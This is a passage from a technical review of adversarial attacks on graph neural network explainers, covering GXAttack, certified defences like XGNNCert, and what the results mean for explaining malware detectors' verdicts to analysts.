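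The transfer results suggest other reasons also contributed. The researchers ran several other explainers, including one that marks edges at random, on the graphs GXAttack had edited. GradCAM and GNN-LRP trace a prediction back through the GNN's internal calculations. The table shows a single run on the same 300-node graph.

| Explainer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
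| PGExplainer | 0.648 | 0.347 | 46% |
| GNNExplainer | 0.711 | 0.397 | 44% |
| GradCAM | 0.708 | 0.397 | 44% |
| GNN-LRP | 0.713 | 0.394 | 45% |
| SubgraphX | 0.532 | 0.375 | 30% |
| Random marking | 0.170 | 0.096 | 44% |

*Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* treats the losses of the working explainers as evidence that the attack transfers. But random marking lost about the same proportion of its accuracy, even though it ignores the GNN and so can't be fooled. On the other five datasets in this comparison, random marking lost 21% to 35%, and PGExplainer lost 30% to 37%.

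One possible cause is that the edits enlarged the target's neighbourhood. Suppose a node's neighbourhood has 24 edges, six of which form the planted house. An explainer that marks the top 25% marks six edges, and if it finds the house its accuracy is 1. If an edit brings in more of the graph and the neighbourhood grows to 40 edges, the explainer marks ten. Even if those include all six edges of the house, the accuracy is only 6/10. The accuracy of random marking would also fall, from about 0.15 to 0.11. GXAttack was also allowed to delete edges of the house, which would make them impossible for an explainer to find.

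This doesn't mean GXAttack failed, because PGExplainer lost proportionally more than random marking on five of the six datasets, and a single run of random marking gives only a rough baseline. But a change in the task probably caused an unknown part of the fall from 0.64 to 0.38. The transfer results are uncertain for the same reason.

### Comparing the two graph studies

One attack changed 65% of an explanation and another lowered explanation accuracy by 0.27, but these figures measure different effects. An explainer that marked half of the correct edges before an edit might mark the other half afterwards, which would be a complete change with no loss of accuracy. Li and colleagues measured only how much the explanation changed, even though they list the chemical groups that make up the correct explanation for MUTAG. Their results therefore can't show whether the new explanations were worse.

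The experiments on whole graphs are also closer to malware detection, since a detector classifies a whole program. GXAttack was tested only on single nodes, where an attacker can concentrate every edit on a small neighbourhood. However, its tests used planted patterns, so explanations can be checked against a known answer, which MUTAG's measure of change doesn't allow.

The evidence from Li and colleagues seems stronger on the narrow question of whether an attacker can change an explanation while keeping the verdict. They protected the original explanation from deletion and used real data, and their attack beat random edits for all three explainers on MUTAG. The size of the effect is less certain, and the attack's margin over random edits is a better measure of it than the headline figure.

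No independent group appears to have repeated either attack since. *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2024 attack defeats two explainers designed to resist edits, but the same five researchers created that attack.

*A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) tests how stable counterfactual explainers are under small random edits. The test added or removed 4% of a graph's edges and put slight noise on the features of 4% of its nodes, which usually affected only one edge or node. None of the explainers remained acceptably robust across all the datasets. Because the edits were random, the test does not measure how much more a deliberate attacker could change the explanations. The results do suggest that the high random baselines on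 MUTAG were not limited to molecules or to explainers that use edge masks.

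## Is a changed explanation an unfaithful one?

*Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* concludes from GXAttack's success that people cannot trust common explanations of GNNs. That conclusion assumes the GNN relied on the same part of the graph before and after the edit. If the edit changed what the GNN relied on, a faithful explanation would change too.

### Three ways to get the same result

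Suppose a detector examines the version of the invoice viewer that both steals passwords and logs keystrokes. Each routine has two edges. The detector scores the routines separately and gives the program the higher score, so either routine is enough for an alert. After someone edits the program, its score falls from 0.95 to 0.94, and the explainer marks the keystroke routine instead of the password routine. At least three events could produce this result.

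The detector may have switched from relying on the password routine to relying on the keystroke routine, because the edit made the first unrecognisable to it and the second recognisable. In that case, both explanations were correct when the explainer produced them. Zhao, Luo and colleagues warn in *On Consistency in Graph Neural Network Interpretation* that two inputs can get the same output for different reasons.

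The explainer may have made a mistake. In that case, the detector still relies on the password routine and has never recognised the keystroke routine, but the edit led the explainer's search to the wrong one. People usually mean this when they call an explanation fragile.

The detector may also have recognised both routines all along, with the explainer picking a different one after the edit. Suppose the explainer minimises $-\log P$ plus a penalty of 0.1 per edge, as in the photo viewer example. If the password routine alone scores 0.95 and the keystroke routine alone 0.94, their losses are 0.251 and 0.262. Marking both would give a loss of 0.451, so the explainer marks only the password routine. If an edit lowers that routine's score to 0.93, its loss rises to 0.273 and the explainer marks the keystroke routine instead. A drop of 0.02 in one routine's score has changed the whole explanation.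 *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) makes a similar criticism of explainers that look for the smallest subgraph that preserves a prediction, since several subgraphs may do so.

The table shows the detector's internal behaviour and the effect of removing a routine from the edited program. A missing or unrecognised routine scores 0.05.

| | Detector switched | Explainer erred | Either routine is enough |
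|---|---|---|---|
| Password routine, before → after | 0.95 → 0.05 | 0.95 → 0.94 | 0.95 → 0.93 |
| Keystroke routine, before → after | 0.05 → 0.94 | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0.94 → 0.94 |
| Whole program, before → after | 0.95 → 0.94 | 0.95 → 0.94 | 0.95 → 0.94 |
| Edited program without the keystroke routine | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Edited program without the password routine | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Edited program without either | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

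The usual $\text{Fid}_+$ test removes the newly marked keystroke routine. The score drops by 0.89 if the detector switched routines, by only 0.01 if either routine is enough, and not at all if the explainer erred. So this test alone can't distinguish a wrong explanation from a correct one that marks one of two sufficient routines. Removing the previously marked password routine does distinguish them, because the score then drops sharply only if the explainer erred.

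A tester should run the same removals on the original program, because the first explanation may have been the wrong one and the edit may have happened to correct it.

Removals from a real program leave something unlike anything in the training data, so the results are less clear than in the table. There is some evidence that such tests still work. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) scored explainers by whether the part they marked was necessary and sufficient, and found that these scores correlated strongly with explanation accuracy on three datasets with known answers. But such benchmarks usually have only one cause for each label, as *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) points out, so they rarely test what happens when either of two patterns is enough for the label.

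An unfaithful explanation can also pass tests of faithfulness. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* finds that when GNNs produce their own explanations, those explanations can be completely unrelated to how the GNN infers its labels. Most measures of faithfulness can fail to detect this.

### Why a gradient can turn while the score stands still

*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) gives a geometric account of how explanations change. Unlike Ghorbani and colleagues, Dombrowski and colleagues chose the false explanation in advance. For each of six explanation methods, they slightly altered 100 photographs so that each one's explanation resembled that of a different photograph. The classifier's labels never changed, and the median change in its output was about 0.001.

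Inputs with the same score form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the score's gradient is perpendicular to that surface at each point. An edit that moves the input along the surface doesn't change the score, but it changes the gradient's direction if the surface bends. On a circular contour with a radius of 10, a move of length 1 turns the gradient by about 6 degrees. If the radius is 0.5, the same move turns it by about 115 degrees, and different features may then appear the most important.

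Dombrowski and colleagues prove a limit on how far the gradient can turn:

$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p, p_0) \le \beta C\, d(p, p_0)$$

Here $h$ is the gradient rescaled to length 1, $d$ is the distance between the two inputs along the surface, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature nearby. The constant $C$ depends on the network's weights, and $\beta$ controls how abruptly its neurons respond. The formula gives no guarantee for the many networks whose neurons have a sharp corner in their response, because that corresponds to an infinite $\beta$. Two images that look almost identical can also be far apart along a folded surface.

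The gradient of the edited dog picture correctly describes how the score would respond to a tiny further change. Whether it is faithful depends on what we want from it. If we want to know what made the classifier recognise a dog, it is hard to believe that the answer changed to resemble the explanation of a cat while the output moved by only 0.001. Dombrowski and colleagues could also recover the original explanations by smoothing the explanation process and leaving the classifier unchanged. Both points suggest that the explainer erred, in the sense that it correctly measured the response to tiny changes when we wanted to know something broader.

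*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) adds another reason to doubt gradients, because they partly reflect how the classifier behaves on inputs that never occur. Suppose two features $a$ and $b$ are equal in every real program. The scores $a$ and $5a - 4b$ then agree on every real program, but their gradients with respect to $b$ are $0$ and $-4$.

This argument applies only loosely to graphs. The theorem covers plain gradients, whereas GNNExplainer and PGExplainer learn edge masks. An edge is also either present or absent, so an attacker can't change a graph in arbitrarily small steps. GXAttack changed the predicted probability by an average of 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the dataset, which is roughly a hundred times the change in output caused by the edits to the photographs. It is therefore much less safe to assume that the basis for the GNN's prediction stayed the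 same.

### A planted pattern may not be what the model uses

Planted patterns seem to avoid these difficulties, since they supply a right answer to compare with. But they show how someone built the dataset, and a GNN may have learned to classify it in another way. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) made this argument in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, which Chaszczewicz (2023) summarises in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*

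Faber and colleagues object to removal tests because of either-or cases like the one in the toy detector, and because removal produces inputs unlike the training data. They therefore prefer planted patterns, but only if the dataset avoids several pitfalls.

A GNN can separate graphs with pattern A from graphs with pattern B by detecting only B and predicting "A" by default when B is absent. An explainer that highlights pattern A then gets a full score for an unfaithful explanation, because the GNN doesn't use A.

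A GNN may also need only part of the pattern to predict correctly. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) examined the five-node house that Ying and colleagues planted in their tests. For several types of node, the square or the triangle inside the house led to the correct prediction nearly as reliably as the whole house. The house has six edges, the square four and the triangle three. If a GNN relies only on the square, a perfectly faithful explanation has an accuracy of 4/6, or 0.67, by the Jaccard index. If an edit makes the GNN rely on the triangle instead, the accuracy of a perfectly faithful explanation falls to 0.50. A study that measured only accuracy would record this as a successful attack, even though the explainer made no mistake.

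An explainer can also be accurate without reporting what the GNN relied on. *GraphFramEx* compared explainers on artificial benchmarks and found that personalized PageRank did best, even though it ranks nodes by the links around them and doesn't use the GNN.

These possibilities also arise in real data. In *DT+GNN*, Müller, Martinkus and colleagues (2022) built a GNN out of decision trees so that people can read each step of its reasoning. It identified enzymes in a collection of proteins by counting certain chemical structures and ignored how they were connected. Any explanation that attributed its decisions to a few connections would be unfaithful, even if it looked sensible to a chemist.

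Faber and colleagues built three datasets to avoid the pitfalls. GNNExplainer did not perform well on them, gradient-based methods had mixed results, and no method did well on all three.

### What the graph attacks establish

The GXAttack paper took these objections into account by generating its graphs with a tool from Agarwal and colleagues that is designed to avoid redundant patterns, trivial explanations and poorly trained GNNs. This makes the accuracy scores for the unedited graphs more credible. But these safeguards apply to the graphs as generated, and an attacker's edits may add new evidence.

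One of their own checks also gives some reason to doubt that accuracy measures faithfulness. Explanations were about equally accurate whether the GNN had classified a node correctly or wrongly. But Faber and colleagues had argued that a GNN may not use the planted pattern when it makes a mistake, in which case faithful explanations of mistakes should match the pattern less often.

The changes in probability give a better idea of what happened inside the GNN. The table groups the nodes of the 300-node graph by how confident the GNN was in each node's label before the attack.

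| Probability before the attack | Average change in probability | Fall in explanation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.353 | 0.365 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.268 | 0.293 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.181 | 0.300 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.103 | 0.307 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.003 | 0.165 |

No labels changed in any of these groups. With only two classes, the predicted probability of a first-row node's label could fall by at most 0.1 before the label flipped, so an average change of 0.353 must consist mostly of increases, to around 0.9. The edits had given the GNN much stronger evidence for its original label, and a faithful explainer should probably mark some of that new evidence. For these nodes, the fall in accuracy is weak evidence that the explainer is unfaithful.

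The last row is stronger evidence against the explainer, because accuracy fell by 0.165 while the probability hardly changed. But the evidence the GNN adds up could still have changed a lot, because the logistic function turns a total of 6 into 0.998 and a total of 10 into 0.99995. Reporting the totals as well as the probabilities would help. Some of the fall in accuracy may also come from the larger neighbourhoods, which made even random marking less accurate.

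Li and colleagues required only that the label stay correct, and they don't report probabilities in their main results. Neither they nor the GXAttack researchers report fidelity for the edited graphs in their main results. The GXAttack researchers hypothesise that small edits very likely preserve "the essence of the learned predictive models" if the prediction stays the same, but they don't test this.

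There is some reason to think many of the new explanations were at least partly faithful. GNNExplainer searches for edges that preserve the current prediction, so if the search works, the new edges should be roughly sufficient for that prediction. Redundant evidence is also likely in MUTAG, where one molecule can contain two NO₂ groups. If an explainer switches from one group to the other, its explanation has changed but isn't necessarily wrong.

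Li and colleagues never deleted the original explanatory edges, so they could have done a simple check for unfaithfulness by calculating the explainer's loss on the edited graph twice, once with the old edges marked and once with the new ones. If the old edges had the lower loss, the explainer had failed to find the better explanation by its own measure. If the losses were about equal, the two explanations were about equally good by that measure. If the new edges had a much lower loss, the GNN had probably come to rely on them. Without this check, the experiments show that explanations are unstable, but not how often they are unfaithful.

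### A faithful explanation can still mislead an analyst

Stability, faithfulness and usefulness are separate properties. Stability is how similar one explanation is to another, faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model, and usefulness is whether an explanation helps someone do their job.

Stability can even be a bad sign. Chaszczewicz describes an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues (2018) in which many explanation methods produced similar-looking maps for a properly trained image classifier and one trained on random labels, even though the maps should have been completely different.

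Someone might object that none of this matters to a deceived analyst. Suppose an edit makes the detector rely on a harmless routine that resembles malware, while the password theft stays in the program. The explainer marks the harmless routine and passes every fidelity test. The analyst reads the routine, finds nothing wrong and closes the alert as a false positive. Although the explanation correctly identifies what the detector relied on, it leads the analyst to miss the password theft.

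This reply seems correct. Being sent to the wrong code wastes the analyst's time whether or not the detector relied on that code. This is true even if the mistake is arguably the analyst's, since a detector can flag a dangerous program for a bad reason. Dombrowski and colleagues raise a similar worry about doctors who rely on explanations to make clinical decisions. An attacker who can steer the explanation is a problem for people in these positions even if the explainer works perfectly.

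The cause of the change matters for deciding what to repair. If the explainer erred, a better explainer would help. If the detector switched to relying on harmless code, a more faithful explainer would only mark that code more reliably, so the vendor has to fix the detector. If either of two malicious routines is enough for detection, the explanation may not mislead the analyst, since someone who looks for stolen passwords and finds a keystroke logger has still found malware. An explainer that listed every part sufficient for detection would be more useful in that case.

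We need experiments with people to learn how often explanations mislead them in practice, and the results can depend on small details. Chaszczewicz compares two studies of credit card fraud that used the same task and the same group of experts. Jesus and colleagues (2021) found that the experts did better with explanations than without them. Amarasinghe and colleagues (2022) changed the set-up slightly and found no significant difference.

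## Do the results carry over to malware detectors?

The attacks that changed an explanation without changing the verdict worked on molecules, shopping networks and artificial graphs. Explanations of malware verdicts can vary widely even when nobody has edited the program, so a test of an attack on these explanations would have to account for that variation.

### Explanations without an attacker

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) compared six explainers on four neural networks, none of them a GNN. Three of the explainers, LIME, SHAP and LEMNA, rely on randomly altered copies of the input. The other three, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), use the network's internal values and involve no randomness. LRP traces the score back through the network one layer at a time.

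The researchers explained the same inputs in three separate runs and measured how many of the top ten features two runs shared. For DAMD, which reads whole Android apps as sequences of instructions, they compared the top 50.

| Network | What it examines | LIME | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | Features of Android apps | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Mimicus+ | Features of PDF files | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
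| DAMD | Instructions of Android apps | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| VulDeePecker | Source code, for security flaws | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

On DAMD, two runs of LIME shared only about two of their top 50 instructions. LIME was fitted to 500 altered copies, while the largest apps have about 520,000 instructions, so most of the ranking was probably random. Someone who compared LIME's explanations before and after editing an app would find an almost complete change, whatever the edit was.

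The three explainers without randomness necessarily scored 1.00 everywhere, so that score alone is a poor reason to prefer them. But two of them, integrated gradients and LRP, also did best when Warnecke and colleagues removed the marked features and measured how quickly the classifier's score fell. On DAMD, these two were the only explainers whose marked instructions had much effect on the verdict.

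Some explanations were empty. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA need some of the altered copies to get the opposite verdict, and random changes rarely make a harmless app look malicious. Warnecke and colleagues estimate that more than 65% of the Drebin+ dataset would get useless explanations for this reason. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to find an attacker's edit by explaining a program that the detector has passed as harmless. (A malicious program that only just passes would probably be easier to explain, because small changes could reverse its verdict.)

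In *Can We Trust Your Explanations?* (2020), Fan, Wei and colleagues (not the team behind GEAttack) tested LIME, SHAP, LEMNA and two explainers that produce if-then rules, Anchor and LORE. They used five collections of Android malware with 1,260 to 9,133 apps each. They described each app by 295 features and classified the apps with random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The five explainers' answers for the same app overlapped by less than 0.3 on average. For one app, LIME counted the permission to read text messages as evidence of malware, while SHAP counted it as evidence against.

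To measure stability, Fan and colleagues trained nearly identical forests of 98 to 101 trees and compared the explanations. LIME and SHAP scored about 0.85, and LEMNA scored below 0.4. This test should have been harder than the earlier study's, which repeated runs on one unchanged network, yet LIME scored far higher. Fewer features can't fully explain the difference, since Mimicus+ has only 135 and LIME scored 0.45 on it. The type of classifier and LIME's settings may matter more. An explainer's stability score on one detector therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will behave on another.

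Another test compared the explanations for apps from the same malware family with those for apps from different families. Across 36 families, LIME's top five features had an average overlap of 0.84 within a family and 0.23 between families. For LEMNA, the figures were 0.18 and 0.04. Fan and colleagues call this robustness and conclude that small changes to an app could easily alter most explanations. But they didn't edit any apps. Two members of a family are different programs, and a classifier may recognise them by different features, so their explanations can differ even when the explainer is working correctly.

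### Explanations of control flow graphs

In *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection*, Shokouhinejad and colleagues studied a GNN that classifies control flow graphs. They describe their data as balanced, although 2,146 of the files were malicious and 510 were harmless. The GNN was right 94.7% of the time, compared with 81% for calling every file malicious.

They compared GNNExplainer and PGExplainer with three gradient-based methods: integrated gradients, the plain gradient, and guided backpropagation, which passes only positive gradients back through the network. For each explainer, they kept between 5% and 95% of the edges and measured the GNN's accuracy on what was left. The gradient methods did best, followed by PGExplainer and then GNNExplainer. The best-known attacks on graph explanations were designed for the last two, so a vendor who followed these results would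 choose an explainer that those attacks weren't designed for. That might offer only limited protection, because the edits that Li and colleagues made to molecules also disturbed explainers of other types.

GNNExplainer did poorly partly because of how the researchers extracted its explanations. Taking the highest-weighted edges from anywhere in the graph tends to leave disconnected fragments. When Shokouhinejad and colleagues instead grew one connected piece outwards from the top edge, using the same edge weights, the GNN's accuracy on GNNExplainer's explanations nearly doubled at most sizes. Some of this gain may not reflect better explanations. Because so many of the files were malicious, accuracy would also rise if the GNN were simply more likely to classify connected pieces as malicious than fragments.

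RankFusion merges the edge rankings from integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. If an edge's two ranks differ by no more than a set threshold, RankFusion uses the larger rank value. Otherwise, it uses the rank from whichever explainer had higher accuracy at that explanation size. With a threshold of 100 places, for example, an edge ranked 900 and 950 gets 950, while an edge ranked 900 and 300 gets the rank from the more accurate explainer. The combined ranking gave higher accuracy than either explainer alone at every size, but the gain over integrated gradients was modest.

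The consistency test is the closest of these experiments to an explanation attack. For each program, Shokouhinejad and colleagues made 20 altered copies, ten with random nodes removed and ten with random edges removed. From a graph with 10,000 edges, they would remove about 110. They kept only the copies that had the same verdict and a similar internal representation in the GNN. (The paper prints the second condition as a cosine similarity below a threshold of 0.01 to 0.03, which would select very dissimilar copies, so it presumably means cosine distance.) They then measured how far fidelity varied across the remaining copies $G'_i$:

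$$\Delta^+ = \max_i \text{Fid}_+(G'_i) - \min_i \text{Fid}_+(G'_i)$$

Shokouhinejad and colleagues calculated $\Delta^-$ from $\text{Fid}_-$ in the same way. $\text{Fid}_+$ generally varied little. $\text{Fid}_-$ varied somewhat more, but they still consider it reasonably stable, especially for the gradient methods.

Checking the internal representation is better than checking only the verdict, because a switch to relying on other code is less likely to go unnoticed. But fidelity can stay the same even when the explainer marks different code. In the invoice viewer where either the password routine or the keystroke routine is enough for an alert, $\text{Fid}_+$ is 0.01 both when the explainer marks the password routine in the original program and when it marks the keystroke routine in the edited one. $\Delta^+$ is then zero even though the whole explanation has changed. The removals were also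 random, so the test is weak evidence about what a deliberate attacker could do.

### Attacks on explanations in security

Kuppa and Le-Khac (2020), in *Black Box Attacks on Explainable Artificial Intelligence(XAI) methods in Cyber Security*, attacked gradient-based explainers on three security datasets and report that their black-box attack could mislead either the explainer alone or both the classifier and the explainer. Mia and Pritom (2025), in *Explainable but Vulnerable*, report that the attack on the explainer alone had a success rate of at least 97.5% on Android malware.

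Mia and Pritom tried to reproduce the attack. The original code wasn't available, so they wrote their own version and ran it on 50 samples from each of four datasets, which covered malware, phishing, network intrusion and fraudulent shopping sites. They counted the attack as successful if the verdict stayed the same and the explanation came very close to a target chosen in advance. It succeeded on 8% of the shopping sites and on none of the other samples. The attack ran for 22 hours on the malware data.

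Chance can't explain a fall from a 97.5% success rate to no successes in 50 attempts. The new version may have left out something important, or the attack may work on the original data but not on these files, which had 29 mostly numerical features. The choice of target could matter too, since a target close to the original explanation is easy to reach. In the one success that Mia and Pritom show, the feature rankings before and after the attack had a correlation of 0.975, where 1 means no change, so an analyst would hardly have noticed the difference.

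A second input-editing attack, meant to change SHAP's explanations, did little better. In the malware example, the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.92, and most of the changes were among unimportant features. The attack also gave some features values far outside their normal range. The attack on the shopping site had a similar flaw, because it gave decimal values to features that count characters. Both attacks therefore achieved very little, even with more freedom than a real attacker would have.

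These failures are consistent with the results on molecules, where any change to the explanation counted as a success. Mia and Pritom tried to produce particular explanations, which is closer to what a malware author needs.

Attacks that changed the model, or the data the explainer uses for comparison, worked much better. Mia and Pritom ran four of these, including the one from Slack and colleagues that hid a classifier's reliance on race. All four hid the importance of a chosen feature, though sometimes the classifier also performed worse. On the intrusion data, one attack cut the feature's average importance from 0.35 to 0.14, and the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 82 to 77.

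*Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) demonstrates a version of this threat for Android malware. Its attacker retrains the detector so that a hidden trigger in an app makes the explainer mark harmless features. In related experiments on images, the trigger changed both the verdict and the explanation. A defence that uses explanations to find triggers recognised ordinary backdoors at least 97% of the time, but these backdoors at most 66% of the time. Guessing would have been right half the time.

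An insider at a vendor, or the supplier of a ready-made model, could retrain a detector this way. These results are therefore a reason to check where a detector came from, but weak evidence about attackers who can only edit programs.

Keeping the detector's internals secret may not stop such attackers from learning about its explanations. Warnecke and colleagues trained substitute networks on the predictions of Drebin+ and Mimicus+, then used LRP to explain both the originals and the substitutes. The top ten features of the original and substitute overlapped by about 0.7 for Drebin+ and 0.55 for Mimicus+. This method required unlimited queries, and the researchers proposed it to help auditors.

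All of these attacks used images or lists of features. Recent security work, such as *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), still studies explanation stability on tabular data. Searches found no published attack on a graph-based malware detector's explanations that was tested with working programs, but they were too limited to rule one out.

### From benchmark graphs to programs

Without a direct test, the best available evidence is a comparison between the graphs that researchers have attacked and the graphs of real programs.

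| | Attacks on benchmark graphs | Attacks on malware detectors | Who probably benefits | Tested for explanations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Often a few hundred edges or fewer near the target | Thousands of edges | Unclear | Only with random edits |
| Direction of edges | Usually ignored | Part of the program's logic | Defender, if the detector uses it | No |
| Permitted edits | Any edges within the budget | Only edits that keep the program working | Defender | No |
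| Nodes | Fixed | The attacker can add code | Attacker | No |
| Checking the explanation | Comparison with a planted pattern, if there is one | An analyst can read and run the program | Defender | Hardly at all |

The molecules that Li and colleagues attacked had 97 edges on average, so their two changes were about 2% of each graph. The same share of the largest control flow graph in the *CFGExplainer* data would be 280 edges. Nobody seems to know whether an attacker would need to change that many or whether a few well-placed changes would be enough. Larger programs also have longer explanations. If the explainer marks 10% of that graph, two new edges can be only two of about 1,360 marked edges.

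This seems to help the defender, but it also means that nobody will read the whole explanation, so an attacker might need to change only the top of the list. Size does not protect the verdict either, since *PhantomCall* evaded detectors on real programs.

Function calls have a direction, unlike chemical bonds. A detector that respects direction gives an attacker fewer useful changes, because information flows only one way along each edge. But Shokouhinejad and colleagues note that some GNNs handle directed graphs badly, and describe one solution that converts the graph into a symmetrical form. A detector that discards direction altogether loses this possible advantage.

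The attacker's need to keep the program working probably helps the defender most. In Li and colleagues' formulation, the attacker can add or remove edges one at a time, and the edited molecule doesn't have to be chemically possible. A malware author has to change code, which can alter several edges and the contents of several nodes at once. Warnecke and colleagues judged in 2019 that applying existing explanation attacks directly to code would probably break it, though they didn't test this and thought someone could adapt the attacks.

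Having to keep the malware working has hindered evasion much less than one might have hoped. Most of the malware that *PhantomCall* edited got past the detectors and still worked, which is a reason to doubt that this requirement will hold back explanation attacks for long. Explanation attacks do seem considerably harder than evasion, which only has to push the detector's score below a threshold. They have to keep the score above the threshold while also moving the explainer's marks to code that an analyst will find innocent.

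On the other hand, a malware author can add whole functions, each with its own contents and connections. Li and colleagues' attack and GXAttack changed only the edges between existing nodes, so the explainer always had the same nodes to choose from. Melis and colleagues explain that adding things to an Android app is also safer for the attacker than removing them, because removal can easily break the malicious behaviour. They point out that discarding code that never runs would force the attacker to make riskier changes to code that does.

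Several studies have shown that added material can change a detector's verdict, but none measured its effect on an explanation, so the attacker's advantage is a reasonable guess. It may be smaller than it seems if the additions are easy to spot, as they were in the main version of *PhantomCall*.

### The analyst as a check

Malware usually has no planted pattern to check an explanation against, but an analyst can use evidence that a benchmark doesn't provide. If the explainer marks `show_invoice` and the analyst finds nothing wrong there, they can read the rest of the program or run it in a sandbox and watch it steal passwords. In that case, the wrong explanation has delayed the analyst without protecting the malware.

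Two studies give some evidence that this kind of checking can work when the explanation is good. Warnecke and colleagues inspected the instructions that LRP and integrated gradients marked in GoldDream, a family of Android malware. In every app from the family, the marked sequence led to code that intercepts text messages and phone calls. Fan and colleagues found that LIME's top features for several families matched behaviours that analysts had documented, such as sending text messages. Nobody had tried to mislead the explainer in either study.

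A separate question is whether analysts would notice a forged explanation. Li and Gadyatskaya (2024), in *Position*, knew of no systematic user study of explainable malware detection, and the only expert evaluation they found had one participant. They also describe a study of people managing diabetes, in which explanations persuaded participants to follow a system's advice even when it was wrong, and did not improve their performance.

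Malware analysts have more training and better tools than those participants, so they may be harder to mislead. But they also have long queues of alerts, and may not run a program once an explanation suggests that the alert was a false positive. The analyst's advantage over a benchmark is therefore plausible but largely untested. An experiment could give analysts both genuine and misleading explanations, with realistic time limits, and count how many malicious programs they dismiss.

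## Which defences keep explanations stable?

Analysts may not notice a forged explanation, so vendors have reason to want an explainer that is hard to manipulate. Researchers usually design one, attack it and report how well it held up. The results are weak evidence about attacks nobody tried, especially attacks by someone who knows how the defence works. A certificate is stronger evidence because it proves that an output cannot change by more than a stated amount under any edit within a stated budget. If the proof's assumptions hold, this limit applies even when the attacker knows the defence.

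### V-InfoR, a defence without a proof

PGExplainer scores an edge from the numbers the GNN computed for its two nodes, so a few corrupted edges can distort the scores. Wang, Yin and colleagues designed *V-InFoR* (2023) to reduce this effect. It learns from many graphs to give each node a range of plausible values instead of a single list of numbers, then samples from that range, so an oddity in one graph should affect the explanation less. It doesn't fix the explanation's size or require it to be connected, because corrupted edges may be scattered.

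Wang and colleagues randomly flipped 20% of the edges in four datasets and compared V-InfoR with six other explainers. They scored explanations by whether the marked part was both sufficient and necessary for the prediction, and V-InfoR beat the best of the others by 9% to 29%. It also did 10% to 14% better on graphs edited by GRABNEL, an attack that changes predictions. But GRABNEL doesn't target the explainer, so this didn't test V-InfoR against an adversary trying to fool it.

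Li and colleagues ran that test in 2025 with the two-edge attack they had published a year earlier, and 48% to 84% of V-InfoR's explanation changed. The comparison is a little unfair, since V-InfoR was built to give sufficient and necessary explanations rather than stable ones. Some of the change may also be due to chance, because V-InfoR draws random samples and Li and colleagues don't report how much its explanations vary across repeated runs. They do report this for GNNExplainer, where 37% to 77% of the marked edges differed between runs, depending on the dataset, over five runs on unedited graphs.

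### How XGNNCert works

The same 2025 paper introduced XGNNCert, which gives a provable guarantee for explanations of whole-graph predictions. ATEX-CF (Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) described this guarantee as the first of its kind. XGNNCert splits the graph among many voters, so each edit can affect only one of them.

It begins by sorting the edges into $T$ groups with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns a piece of text into a large, random-looking number:

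$$i_e = h[\text{str}(u) + \text{str}(v)] \bmod T + 1$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the numbers of the edge's two nodes, padded with leading zeros and joined, so an edge between nodes 12 and 21 becomes "00120021". The hash of this string, modulo $T$, determines the edge's group $i_e$. Because the group depends only on the two node numbers, adding or deleting one edge never changes another edge's group.

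A single group contains too few edges to give an accurate explanation. When Li and colleagues used the groups alone, only 4% to 10% of the marked edges were correct. To add edges, they take the complete graph, in which every node is connected to every other, and sort its edges into groups with the same hash function. They then combine each group of real edges with a random share $p$ of the complete graph's groups, leaving out the one with the same number. With $T = 70$ and $p = 0.3$, this produces 70 hybrid graphs, each containing one group of real edges and 21 groups from the complete graph.

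The GNN classifies every hybrid graph, and the majority label becomes the final prediction. An ordinary explainer, such as PGExplainer, then scores the edges in each hybrid graph that received that label. An edge gets one vote for each of these graphs where its score ranks near the top (the top 30% by default). The explanation consists of the $k$ edges of the original graph with the most votes.

Suppose an attacker adds or deletes $M$ edges. Each edge belongs to one group of real edges, and that group appears in one hybrid graph. The pieces of the complete graph depend only on which nodes exist, so they don't change. At most $M$ hybrid graphs therefore change. Changing one hybrid graph can remove one vote from the leader and add one to a rival, so $M$ edits can reduce a lead by at most $2M$.

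Apart from a rule for ties, the certificate requires two leads to be large enough:

$$n_y - n_b > 2M, \qquad n_l - n_h > 2M$$

The first condition ensures that the verdict does not change. In it, $n_y$ and $n_b$ are the votes for the winning label and the runner-up. The second condition ensures that at least $\lambda$ of the $k$ marked edges stay in the explanation. Here $n_l$ is the vote count of the marked edge ranked $\lambda$-th, and $n_h$ is the vote count of the rival edge ranked $(k - \lambda + 1)$-th. The rivals are the graph's unmarked edges and the $M$ strongest edges an attacker could add.

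Suppose the classifier labels 50 of 70 hybrid graphs as malicious, and we want at least three of five marked edges to survive. The third-strongest marked edge has 33 votes, and the third-strongest rival edge has 18.

| | Votes before | Worst case after 7 edits | Worst case after 8 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 50 | 43 | 42 |
| Harmless | 20 | 27 | 28 |
| Third-strongest marked edge | 33 | 26 | 25 |
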